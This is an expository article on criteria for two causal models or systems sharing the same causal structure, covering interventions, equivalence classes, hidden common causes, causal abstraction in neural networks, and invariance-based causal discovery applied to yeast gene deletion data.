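# When two causal models or systems share the same causal structure

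## What it means to compare two causal models

A causal model is a mathematical description of what depends on what in a system, detailed enough to predict the result of changing one part of it. Scientists often have two models that fit the data equally well, or two systems that behave alike, and must decide whether the causes are the same. For example, an ecologist may compare two species of bacteria with similar growth curves, or an engineer may compare a simulation with the machine it imitates. The answer depends on which of several reasonable definitions of "the same" they use.

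Models that fit the same data equally well can still disagree about the effects of an intervention. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagree with shape-based ones. Shape and hue always go together in the unedited pictures, so a classifier that relies on hue gives the same answers as one that relies on shape, and more pictures of the same kind would not distinguish them. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if the observations never include the cases on which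 the models that fit them differ, any method that learns from observation alone has a worst-case error above a fixed minimum, however much data it gets.

### Variables, functions, noise and graph

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the parts of a causal model with a gas grill. Its variables include the position of the gas knob (0 for off, up to 3 for high), whether someone presses the igniter (0 or 1), the height of the flame and how well done the meat is. Three equations connect them:

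$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Gas level} &= \text{Gas connected} \times \text{Gas knob}\\
\text{Flame} &= \text{Gas level} \times \text{Igniter}\\
\text{Meat cooked} &= \text{Flame} \times \text{Meat on}
\end{aligned}
$$

In each equation, the effect is on the left and its causes are on the right. This order expresses which variables cause which, so terms cannot be moved across the equals sign as they can in ordinary algebra. Drawing an arrow from each variable on the right to the variable on the left gives the model's causal graph. The graph shows that the flame depends on the igniter and the gas level, but not how. A different grill whose burner never gets past medium, with $\text{Flame} = \min(2, \text{Gas level}) \times \text{Igniter}$, has the same graph.

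The grill example leaves out chance, but most causal models include noise, which consists of variables that stand for influences from outside the model, each with a probability distribution. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, write such a model as $x = f(x, e)$, where $x$ is the list of variables the model explains, $e$ is the noise and $f$ collects the functions. Repeatedly drawing values for the noise and solving for $x$ gives the distribution of data that the model predicts. If the arrows never form a loop, there is always exactly one solution. With feedback, there may be none. Bongers and colleagues give a three-variable model with a loop that can be solved until someone fixes one of the variables at 1. This problem helps explain why so much of the literature rules out loops.

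### Interventions

An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing that variable's equation and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the meat is on and someone presses the igniter, so the meat comes out well done. If someone instead holds the flame at low, regardless of the knob and the igniter, the equation for the flame becomes $\text{Flame} = 1$ and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because the change travels only along arrows that lead away from the flame.

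Saying which changes count as interventions takes more care in the world than in the equations. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) defines an intervention for testing whether one variable, $X$, causes another, $Y$. The intervention must account for the whole change in $X$, affect $Y$, if at all, only through $X$, and be uncorrelated with the other causes of $Y$.

Experimenters can easily break these conditions by accident. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer reading and also brings storms, but turning the dial does not cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure before choosing where to set the dial. The dial setting will still be correlated with storms, because the experimenter's choice is correlated with air pressure, the real cause. A drug trial can break the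 conditions in another way, if giving the drug helps patients recover through a placebo effect while the drug itself does nothing.

A natural process can meet Woodward's conditions as well as a person can. The definition uses causal words, so it cannot explain causation to someone who has no notion of it. Woodward replies that one can apply it without already knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$, although one often needs to know a good deal about the process that changes $X$ and about the other causes of $Y$. Woodward also requires a causal relation to be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under such changes to $X$, and the case of yeast gene deletions depends on that requirement.

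### What is on each side of the comparison

Many of the criteria for sameness are equivalence relations. This means that every model matches itself, that if A matches B then B matches A, and that if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. An equivalence relation sorts models into separate classes, as "has the same birthday as" sorts people. "Lives within a mile of" does not sort people this way, because two people can each live within a mile of a third but not of each other. Agreement within a tolerance has the same problem, which matters in practice because experiments always involve some tolerance.

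Bongers and colleagues define a series of equivalence relations for causal models, each strictly stronger than the one before. Two models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same distribution of data. They are interventionally equivalent if they also predict the same distribution whenever someone fixes any of the variables at any values. They are counterfactually equivalent if they also give the same answers about what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. Observational equivalence is weak even with two variables, because *A causes B* and *B causes A* can fit any joint distribution equally well. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013) shows this from the identity $P(a)P(b \mid a) = P(b)P(a \mid b)$. Intervening on A distinguishes the two models, because B responds only if A is the cause.

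When both things being compared are models, both are fully specified, so the comparison is a matter of proof. The difficulty is deciding which differences count. *Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020) distinguishes models with identical variables, models that share only some variables, and the general case, which needs a mapping between the values of one model and the values of the other. Suppose one model has the single equation $E = C$, and another has $D = C$ and $E = D$. The second has an extra step between $C$ and $E$, but Beckers counts the two as equivalent with regard to $C$ and $E$, arguing that a closer look at an arrow can always reveal another variable in the middle of it. If equivalence required the same number of steps, hardly any two models would be equivalent.

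When we compare a model with its target, only the model is written down. The target is part of the world, which we can learn about only by observing it and intervening on it. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with every candidate model that fits the observations, then repeatedly carry out an intervention on which the candidates disagree and discard those that predicted the result incorrectly. They stop when no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates, which took an average of 13.6 edits per picture for their digit classifiers. Every remaining candidate is then guaranteed to agree with the target on every permitted intervention, including untried ones, provided that the original candidates included a correct model. This condition can fail. In some networks the computation bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied, and twenty random checks refuted 69% of the guarantees that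 covered interventions on that unit.

When we compare two systems rather than two models, we may not have a model of either. Jantzen (2016), in *Dynamical Kinds and their Discovery*, asks whether two species of bacteria grow according to equations of the same form, "whatever that form may be", and tests this directly from measurements of the two populations. If this works, researchers could also pool data from other systems of the same kind before they know the law that governs them, or check a complicated simulation against its target without first working out the equations of either. However, a finite set of experiments can show that two systems respond differently to some change but, as Jantzen concedes, cannot show that they respond alike to every possible change.

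### Diagrams that commute

A bank balance of 100 earns 10% interest a year. Doubling it to 200 and then waiting a year gives 220, the same result as waiting a year for it to reach 110 and then doubling it.

$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
100 & \xrightarrow{\ \text{double}\ } & 200\\
{\scriptstyle \text{one year}}\downarrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle \text{one year}}\\
110 & \xrightarrow{\ \text{double}\ } & 220
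\end{array}
$$

Two operations commute when doing them in either order gives the same result. The diagram commutes when both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right corner end at the same value.

Suppose the owner also deposits a fixed 10 each year, after the interest. Doubling first gives 200, then 220 with interest, then 230 with the deposit. Waiting first gives 110, then 120, and doubling that gives 240. The results differ by 10 because doubling at the end also doubles the deposit, so doubling no longer commutes with the passing of a year. Someone who saw only the balances could use this difference to tell the two accounts apart without knowing either account's rule.

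The interest rate doesn't affect the test. At 5% without deposits, both routes lead to 210, so the test detects something more general than the exact rule, which is growth in proportion to the balance. For the account with deposits, a different change commutes with time, which is doubling the balance and adding 100. Starting from 100, making the change first gives 300, which grows to 340 over the year. Waiting first gives 120, which the change also turns into 340. If the balance is measured from −100 instead of zero, this account also simply grows by 10% a year. Whether that makes it the same as the plain account comes up again with logistic growth. A change to a system's state that commutes with its evolution in time is called a dynamical symmetry, the idea behind Jantzen's comparison of bacteria.

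The horizontal arrows can also stand for a translation from one description to another. Two accounts of 60 and 40, both at 10%, grow to 66 and 44, which add up to 110. Adding them first and letting the total of 100 grow also gives 110, so a model of the total alone can replace the model of the two accounts for this purpose. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, state the general condition for a detailed model $\mathcal{L}$ and a simpler model $\mathcal{H}$:

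$$
\Pr{}_{\mathcal{H}^{\omega(i)}} = \tau\left(\Pr{}_{\mathcal{L}^{i}}\right) \quad \text{for every permitted intervention } i
$$

Here $\tau$ translates states of the detailed model into states of the simpler one, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. One route is to intervene on the detailed model and translate the outcome. The other is to translate the intervention and carry it out on the simpler model. If both routes always give the same distribution, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. The results can match for a particular noise distribution even though the mechanisms differ, so Saulus and colleagues also use a stricter version that requires a match for every noise distribution in the detailed model. Most of the tests in the cases that follow also compare two routes through a diagram of this form, though the arrows represent different things.

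### Neural networks as causal models

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer uses the network's weights to turn the list of numbers from the layer before into a new list, called the activations. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes down the resulting procedure. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention on such a network as fixing some of its activations at chosen values while the rest of the computation runs as usual.

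A neural network is itself a causal model. In the framework of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the architecture supplies the variables and the weights supply the functions. Experimenters can read every variable and set any of them as often as they like, which is rare in experimental work.

### Four things "same structure" can mean

Two models or systems may have the same graph, the same functions, the same response to interventions, or a law of the same form, and they can match in one of these respects but differ in another. The two grills have the same graph but differ in a function. The bank accounts at 5% and 10% follow laws of the same form, but their functions differ, and so do their balances after a year. Beckers's two models have different graphs, but $E$ responds to a change in $C$ the same way in both.

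Two causal models can match perfectly under intervention and still have different functions. Bongers and colleagues show this with two variables that take the values +1 and −1. In both models a fair coin $E_1$ sets $X_1$. One model has $X_2 = X_1 E_2$, where $E_2$ is another fair coin, and the other has $X_2 = E_2$. In both models, $X_2$ is still fifty-fifty when $X_1$ is fixed at either value, and $X_1$ is still fifty-fifty when $X_2$ is fixed, so no number of these experiments can distinguish the models. But they disagree about what would have happened in a particular run. If $X_1$ was −1 and $X_2$ was +1, the product model implies that $E_2$ was −1, so $X_2$ would have been −1 had $X_1$ been +1. In the other model, $X_2$ would have stayed at +1.

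For neural networks the gap is a practical problem, because the researcher also chooses how to translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron encodes whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but nothing else in the model uses it, so the outputs don't change. A translation can still combine this neuron with the activations that make the next verb singular or plural. Under interventions made through that translation, the subject's gender controls the verb, which it never does when the model runs normally. The paper also reports such spurious features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a network to be using it.

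## Three-variable models that fit the same data

Suppose three people, X, Y and Z, play a whispering game. In each round, one of them starts with a message that is equally likely to be yes or no, and each listener mishears it one time in five. All three write down what they think the message is. An observer who sees only the notes wants to know who told whom. If X and Z never talk directly, there are three possibilities: X tells Y, who tells Z (X→Y→Z); Z tells Y, who tells X (X←Y←Z); or Y tells both of them (X←Y→Z).

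The observer cannot tell from the notes who started. Whoever it was, all three write yes in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of rounds, and each of the other seven combinations of notes also has the same frequency under all three arrangements. The observer can rule out X→Y←Z, in which X and Z start with separate messages and Y listens to both, because X and Z would then agree in only half the rounds. When a single message goes round, they agree in 68% of rounds, including 64% in which both listeners hear correctly and 4% in which two mistakes cancel out.

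### Links and colliders

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives the general rule. Verma and Pearl call two graphs equivalent if, for any choice of probabilities in one, some choice in the other gives the same distribution of data. Graphs without hidden variables are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, like Y in X→Y←Z, and it is unshielded if X and Z have no link between them. The rule applies to graphs over the same variables, so models with different variables need a translation, as the total cholesterol case shows.

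The rule works because links and unshielded colliders determine which variables are independent of which. When a single message goes round, X's note helps to predict Z's only if the observer hasn't seen Y's. In rounds where Y wrote yes, Z writes yes 80% of the time whatever X wrote, so X and Z are independent given Y. Now suppose Y is a collider: X and Z choose separately, and Y writes yes if both of them wrote yes and no otherwise. X's note alone doesn't help to predict Z's, but if Y wrote no and X wrote yes, Z must have written no, so X and Z are dependent given Y. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent.

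A direct link between X and Z would make the collider undetectable from the data, because X and Z would then be dependent whether or not we condition on Y. Three variables allow 25 directed graphs without cycles, which fall into 11 classes under the rule. The largest class contains the six graphs that link every pair of variables. These graphs imply no independences, so each can fit any data.

Verma and Pearl summarise each class with a "pattern", a graph that keeps only the arrowheads that all members of the class share. Some arrows can determine the direction of others. Suppose X and Z both have arrows into Y, and Y is also linked to a fourth variable, W, which has no link to X or Z. The link between Y and W must point towards W, because an arrow from W to Y would create new colliders at Y.

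They also give a procedure for finding the pattern from data. It first links every pair of variables that no set of other variables makes independent. Then, where two unlinked variables share a neighbour, it checks whether they stay independent when the neighbour is added to the set that makes them independent. If they don't, the neighbour is a collider. Finally, it adds any further arrowheads that the colliders force. The procedure assumes that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from a numerical coincidence. It can also need a lot of data, because the number of observations required for a reliable check grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed.

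### What an intervention adds

The difference between observing and intervening is easiest to see with two people, X and Y, who each write yes (1) or no (0) in every round. X speaks first, with $P(X=1)=0.5$, and Y mishears one time in five, so $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)=0.8$ and $P(Y=1 \mid X=0)=0.2$. Both write yes in 40% of rounds, both write no in 40%, and each kind of mismatch occurs in 10%. These percentages are the same if Y speaks first, with $P(Y=1)=0.5$, and X mishears one time in five.

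Now the observer hands X a card reading "yes", and X uses that instead of any other message. Writing $\mathrm{do}(X=1)$ for this intervention,

$$
P(Y=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(X=1)) =
\begin{cases}
0.8 & \text{if } X \to Y\\
0.5 & \text{if } Y \to X
\end{cases}
$$

If X speaks to Y, Y usually hears the yes. If Y speaks to X instead, the card doesn't affect Y, who still writes yes half the time.

An observer can sometimes infer the direction from passive data if they know what kind of function connects the variables. Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, discuss models in which the effect is the cause XOR independent noise. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same, so here the noise is 1 whenever the listener mishears.

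Suppose X speaks first and says yes in 60% of rounds, and Y still mishears one time in five. Y then writes yes in 56% of rounds. X's note differs from Y's in 14% of the rounds where Y wrote yes and in 27% of those where Y wrote no. If Y were the speaker, X would have to mishear "no" about twice as often as "yes". An observer who knew that both mistakes were equally likely could therefore conclude that X spoke first. When X says yes exactly half the time, both rates are 20% and the observer can't tell who spoke first. An observer who doesn't know how the mistakes arise can't tell in either case, because with unrestricted functions either direction fits any data.

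### Which experiments settle which arrows

With three people, it matters who gets the card. The table shows how often each of the other two writes "yes" after one person receives a "yes" card.

| Arrangement | Card to X | Card to Y | Card to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | Y 80%, Z 68% | X 50%, Z 80% | X 50%, Y 50% |
| X←Y←Z | Y 50%, Z 50% | X 80%, Z 50% | X 68%, Y 80% |
| X←Y→Z | Y 50%, Z 50% | X 80%, Z 80% | X 50%, Y 50% |

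Intervening on Y distinguishes all three models: X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. Intervening on X shows only whether X causes Y. If it doesn't, the observer still can't tell whether Y causes Z or Z causes Y.

Whether two graphs are equivalent therefore depends on which experiments are available. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) defines two graphs as equivalent under a list of interventions if they can generate the same collections of distributions under those interventions. Adding an experiment to the list can split an equivalence class but cannot merge two classes.

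*Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes a simple way to work out the new classes without calculating any probabilities. One adds a variable to the graph for each experiment, with arrows into whatever the experiment sets, and then applies the test for passive data to the larger graph. Here the new variable is C, for the card. When the card goes to X, the graph gains the arrow C→X. X is then an unshielded collider, C→X←Y, if Y speaks to X, but not if X speaks to Y. The arrangements in which Y or Z starts both gain this collider, so they stay in the same class, as in the table. When the card goes to Y instead, the three arrangements gain different colliders, or none, so each is in its own class.

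An experiment identifies the direction of a link when it sets exactly one of the two variables the link connects, according to *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011). Setting both X and Y at once therefore reveals nothing about the link between them, because the experiment overrides any effect either would have had on the other.

If there are no hidden variables, experiments on every subset of the variables can distinguish any two graphs. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) point out in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* that knowing the order of events can also distinguish them. X→Y→Z requires X to come first and Z last, X←Y←Z requires the reverse, and X←Y→Z requires Y to come first, so no single order allows two of them. For any number of variables, two different graphs that fit the same time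 order are never equivalent, even for passive data.

### Experiments that cannot reveal a counterfactual

In the hierarchy of Bongers and colleagues, interventional equivalence implies observational equivalence because doing nothing counts as an intervention. Counterfactual equivalence, in turn, implies interventional equivalence. They define counterfactuals using a "twin" model, which has two copies of every variable, driven by the same noise. One copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened, and each can receive its own intervention. Making the same intervention in both copies is the same as running an ordinary experiment, so models that agree on every counterfactual also agree on every experiment.

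Neither implication works in reverse, as the two-person game shows for experiments and the two-coin models from the previous section show for counterfactuals. With the coins' outcomes written as 0 and 1, those models are Y = U and Y = X XOR U, where X and U are fair coins. All four combinations of the coins are equally likely:

| X | U | Y = U | Y = U, had X differed | Y = X XOR U | Y = X XOR U, had X differed |
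|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A different X would have changed Y in every round of the XOR model and in no round of the other. The graphs also differ, because only the XOR model has an arrow from X to Y. X appears in that model's function for Y, but by Bongers and colleagues' definition it isn't a direct cause, because no intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. This depends on U being exactly fair. If U is 1 in 60% of rounds, then in the XOR model Y is 1 in 60% of rounds when someone sets X to 0 and in 40% when they set it to 1. Verma and Pearl's procedure assumes that coincidences like this fair coin don't occur. Their criterion compares everything two graphs could produce, so a graph with the arrow is not equivalent to one without it. Bongers and colleagues compare two fully specified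 models, and these two match because U is fair.

Models with the same graph and the same functions can also imply different counterfactuals. Bongers and colleagues give an example from the statistician Philip Dawid about a medical treatment. Each patient has two noise terms, one that determines the outcome with treatment and one the outcome without it. Both terms follow the same normal distribution, and their correlation is ρ. If ρ is 1, treatment makes no difference to anyone. If ρ is −1, patients who do well without treatment would do badly with it. A randomised trial gives identical results in both cases, because it shows only one of the two outcomes for each patient. The average effect is zero either way, but working out whether treatment would have helped a particular patient requires knowing ρ.

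Counterfactually equivalent models can still differ in their noise variables. If one coin determines X and another determines Y, swapping the coins doesn't change the answer to any question about actual or hypothetical values of X and Y.

### Hidden common causes

So far the observer has recorded every variable that affects more than one of the others. If the observer has missed one, two people may write the same thing because someone unseen has spoken to both. Ansanelli and colleagues give the example of patients who take a drug and recover more often than those who don't. The drug may work, or something unrecorded may make people more likely both to take it and to recover. Randomly assigning the drug breaks any connection between taking it and the hidden cause, so any remaining correlation between the drug and recovery must come from the drug.

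Verma and Pearl extended their patterns to models with hidden variables by adding double-headed arrows, which mark a link between two variables that neither one's effect on the other can explain. But these patterns still represent only independences, and hidden variables can also constrain the observed data in other ways. So two graphs may be Markov equivalent without being observationally equivalent.

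For instance, suppose a clinic sends letters to randomly chosen patients (X), encouraging them to take a drug (Y) that may affect recovery (Z). The patients' general health, which nobody records, affects both Y and Z. The letter can affect recovery only through the drug. This causal graph implies no independences among X, Y and Z, so no independence test on them can rule it out. But if every patient took the drug and exactly those who received a letter recovered, the data would rule out the graph, because the letter would have changed recovery without changing who took the drug.

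Less extreme data can break the same limit, which is one of the "instrumental inequalities" that Judea Pearl derived:

$$
\max_x P(Y{=}1, Z{=}0 \mid X{=}x) + \max_x P(Y{=}1, Z{=}1 \mid X{=}x) \le 1
$$

If the graph is right, the letter cannot change whether a given patient would recover after taking the drug. The first term includes only patients who would not recover, and the second only those who would, so together they cannot exceed 100% of patients, but in the example they add up to 200%.

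Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025), in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*, classified every causal structure on three visible variables in a fixed time order. Eight ways to draw arrows between the visible variables and nine ways to arrange the hidden common causes give 72 structures. Passive data can distinguish all eight structures without hidden causes, but it can sort the full 72 into only 15 classes. Five of these classes have inequality constraints, and independence tests can single out only ten of the 15. With four visible variables, at least 85% of the classes have inequality constraints and independence tests single out fewer than 10%, so methods that rely only on these tests miss most of the distinctions that passive data could support.

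Ansanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that interventions can distinguish all 72 structures if an experimenter can set any subset of the visible variables and observe the rest. The experimenter needs to be able to set each variable to only one of its values. This matters when, for example, researchers can ask people to stop smoking but cannot ethically ask them to start.

The experimenter has to consider the results of the different experiments together, though. Suppose that the notes of X, Y and Z match in every ordinary round, and that Y and Z still match each other when X receives a card. One explanation is that a hidden person speaks to all three. Another is that one hidden person speaks to X and Z, a second speaks to Y and Z, and X speaks to Y. This second structure can account for the ordinary rounds if X and Z copy the hidden person they share and Y copies X. It can account for the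 rounds with a card if Y and Z copy the hidden person they share. But it cannot do both with the same set of functions. The statistician Robin Evans had classified the two structures as indistinguishable because he compared the results of one experiment at a time.

Even every experiment of this kind cannot reveal some facts about the hidden variables. If one hidden variable affects X, Y and Z, experiments on the visible variables cannot detect a second that affects only X and Y, because the first could carry the same information. Nor can they reveal whether a hidden cause has hidden causes of its own. These limits apply when the hidden causes are ordinary random variables. If they are quantum systems, passive observation alone can distinguish some structures that would otherwise be indistinguishable.

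## Yeast gene deletions: whether a mechanism stays the same under intervention

An experimenter can intervene on every combination of three variables, but nobody can delete every combination of yeast's more than 6,000 genes. However, if one gene's activity depends directly on a second gene's, the rule that connects them should be the same in normal yeast as in strains that lack some third gene. Researchers can therefore search for causes by looking for rules that stay the same across strains.

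This search relies on Woodward's requirement that a causal relation be invariant under interventions on the cause. Ohm's law meets this requirement because it still gives the right current when someone changes the voltage across a wire. It doesn't have to hold under every intervention, such as one that melts the wire. A man who takes birth control pills never gets pregnant, but he wouldn't get pregnant without them either, so the pills are not the cause.

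### Cartwright's two theorems

*Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* (Cartwright, 2003) shows that whether invariance proves causation depends on what counts as an intervention. The theorems apply to deterministic systems in which each effect is a weighted sum of its causes. Among other conditions, no two quantities may cause each other, a causal law must stay correct when one replaces a cause with its own causes, and quantities may be related only as the causal laws imply, which rules out lasting coincidences.

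In the earlier barometer example, suppose that air pressure $P$ determines both the reading $B$ and the strength of the storm $S$, all measured from their averages:

$$
B = P, \qquad S = -2P
$$

Then $S = -2B$ is also true. To test an equation, Cartwright replaces the law for a quantity on its right-hand side with a fixed value, as in the gas grill example. With $B$ fixed at 5, $S = -2P$ still holds but $S = -2B$ fails. With $P$ fixed at any value, $S = -2P$ still holds. The first theorem states that a true equation is causally correct exactly when it remains true whenever one or more of the quantities on its right-hand side are fixed in this way, at any values.

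An intervention in this sense changes the laws, whereas the second set of theorems concerns interventions that change only the values of the quantities. As long as pressure alone sets the barometer, $S = -2B$ holds in every situation the laws allow, so this invariance cannot distinguish a cause from a side effect. Cartwright therefore tests whether an equation correctly predicts how much the effect changes when a supposed cause changes. This test requires each quantity to have its own outside influence that can vary freely. If the barometer's temperature $T$ also affects its reading, so that $B = P + T$, then warming the barometer raises $B$ but doesn't change $S$. Any equation that lists $B$ as a cause of $S$ gets this wrong. An equation that predicts all such changes correctly has the right weights for the causes it lists, even if it omits others.

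This works only if every other outside influence stays fixed, including unknown ones. If $P$ and $T$ are independent and have equal variance, the equation that best predicts $S$ from $B$ alone is $S = -B$. Warming the barometer by one unit refutes it, because $S$ doesn't change. But if the pressure happens to rise by one unit at the same time, $B$ rises by 2 and $S$ falls by 2, as the equation predicts.

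Researchers often manipulate a system to avoid such coincidences, since a change they choose arbitrarily is unlikely to coincide with a change in something else. Cartwright replies that it sometimes does, for instance when a placebo effect accompanies a drug, and that natural variation of the right kind would work just as well. A more serious difficulty is that an experimenter has to know, before using either theorem, whether a planned trial will change the laws or only the values, and Cartwright doesn't know how to tell.

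Kawalec (2013), in *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, objects to the first theorem in both directions. The theorem compares an equation with nature's laws, but a scientist has only a set of models that fit the data. If X causes Y and no third variable helps settle the direction, some of those models will have Y causing X, so a correct equation may not hold in all of them. This objection limits what a scientist can do with the theorem but doesn't refute it, because it changes Cartwright's definitions.

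Conversely, inferring causation from invariance requires ruling out hidden common causes. Kawalec cites the statistician David Freedman's example of cervical cancer. Researchers variously blamed it on tissue irritation, syphilis, herpes and chlamydia before they identified certain types of human papillomavirus, which is sexually transmitted. Freedman concluded that confounding had misled the earlier researchers. The first theorem avoids this problem only because it takes the whole causal system as given.

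### Invariance without manipulation

Social scientists mostly work with surveys and censuses, and cannot intervene on the people in them. Russo (2010), in *Correlational data, causal hypotheses, and validity*, argues that Woodward's test is of little use to them, because it concerns what would happen under interventions that nobody carries out. They can instead check whether a relation is stable in the data they have, for example from one period to the next.

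Russo thinks a model should agree with background knowledge and describe a plausible mechanism, as well as being stable. If mothers' education seems to improve their children's chances of survival, researchers should be able to explain the steps by which schooling affects health. In a later article, *What Invariance Is and How to Test for It*, Russo still treats invariance as central to assessing causal claims, with or without experiments, but repeats that passing the test doesn't establish a cause.

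Cartwright's argument that variation matters, rather than manipulation, supports Russo on the first point. It also explains why observational tests are weaker. Many things change between one census and the next, and a relation can stay the same because several changes happen to cancel out.

### Searching for invariant predictors

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned invariance into a statistical method. The data must come from at least two environments, such as normal yeast and yeast with deletions. The researcher chooses a target variable $Y$ and assumes that some set $S^*$ of the other variables satisfies the same equation in every environment $e$:

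$$
Y^e = \mu + \sum_{k \in S^*} \gamma_k X_k^e + \varepsilon^e
$$

The weights $\gamma_k$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the variables in $S^*$. The other variables may otherwise change in any way. The direct causes of $Y$ meet these conditions if nobody has intervened on $Y$ and no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causes.

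*Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example in symbols, restated here with plants. Suppose a plant's height equals the water it gets plus noise, and its shadow's length is twice its height plus noise. In a greenhouse, the water and both noise terms each have a variance of 1. Outdoors, the standard deviations of the water and the shadow's noise double. The table shows the best linear prediction of height from each set of variables.

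| Predictors | Weights, greenhouse | Weights, outdoors | Error variance, greenhouse | Error variance, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| Shadow | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shadow and water | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Shadow and water together predict height most accurately in both places, but their weights differ between the two. Only the equation that predicts height from water alone is the same in both, and water is the only cause of height.

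With real data, the method tests every set of variables and keeps the sets for which it cannot reject invariance. Several sets often pass, so the method reports only the variables that appear in all of them. It estimates the size of each effect by combining the confidence intervals from all the sets that passed, which makes the interval wider when the sets give different estimates.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the reported set $\hat{S}$ satisfies

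$$
P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha
$$

The proof takes one step. The true set passes its test with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and whenever it does, the variables common to all the sets that passed must belong to it. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables the interventions affected or work out the graph.

The guarantee limits only false claims, so the method can meet it by reporting no causes. With a single environment it always reports none, because the empty set always passes. It can also miss causes when there are several environments. Suppose that $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3$. Without interventions, the two causes partly cancel and $Y = \varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_Y$. Fixing $X_2$ at zero gives the same result. Fixing $X_3$ at zero gives $Y = X_2 + \varepsilon_Y$. If $X_2$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon_3$, then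 $Y$ has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes and the method reports neither cause.

This example depends on fixing the variables exactly at their averages. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, we could find every direct cause of $Y$ with unlimited data by fixing each other variable in its own experiment at a value other than its average. A single experiment is almost always enough if it intervenes on a direct cause of $Y$ that depends directly on all the other direct causes.

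If the assumptions are wrong, the true set may fail its test. If every other set fails too, the method reports nothing, which is harmless. If a wrong set passes, the result can be wrong. But Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the variables the method reports will still be direct or indirect causes of $Y$, not effects of it.

The test doesn't require manipulation. The same researchers used records of 4,739 American pupils to study what affects whether someone earns a bachelor's degree. They treated pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college as one environment and the rest as another. Of 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed. Across all of those sets, only two effects were clearly different from zero: higher test scores made a degree more likely, and having a father without one made it less likely. Russo recommends this kind of observational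 test, but nobody could check the answer with an experiment.

### Eight predictions about yeast

Peters and colleagues could check their predictions about yeast against the measured effects of gene deletions. Their data cover the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The researchers divided the deletions into three equal groups and held out each group in turn. To predict the effects of the held-out deletions, they used normal yeast as one environment and the deletions in the other two groups as the second. They left out any deletion of the gene whose activity they were predicting.

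The researchers had too many genes to test every set, so they used a preliminary statistical screen to choose ten candidate causes for each target, then tested sets of up to three. They discarded a target if no set fitted well, and kept a result only if it identified a single cause.

This left eight predictions to check against held-out deletions, and six were correct. A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause moved the target's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its values in normal yeast. About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet this standard, so eight random guesses would average fewer than one success, and the chance of more than four successes would be at most one in a thousand.

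The researchers compared this with the eight strongest predictions from each of several other methods. A method that searched through graphs using the interventional equivalence classes from the three-variable case got two right, as did one that ran independence tests on data from normal yeast alone. Ranking pairs by correlation got one right using normal yeast and two right using all the data. None of these methods did significantly better than guessing.

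Eight predictions are a small sample, and the success rate depended on the settings. With a different preliminary screen, five of eight predictions were correct. With the original screen but a looser requirement for how well a set had to fit, the method made 21 predictions, nine of them correct. All these rates are well above chance, but the method achieves them by making very few predictions. By the same 1% standard, more than 800,000 of the roughly nine million possible pairs would count as effects.

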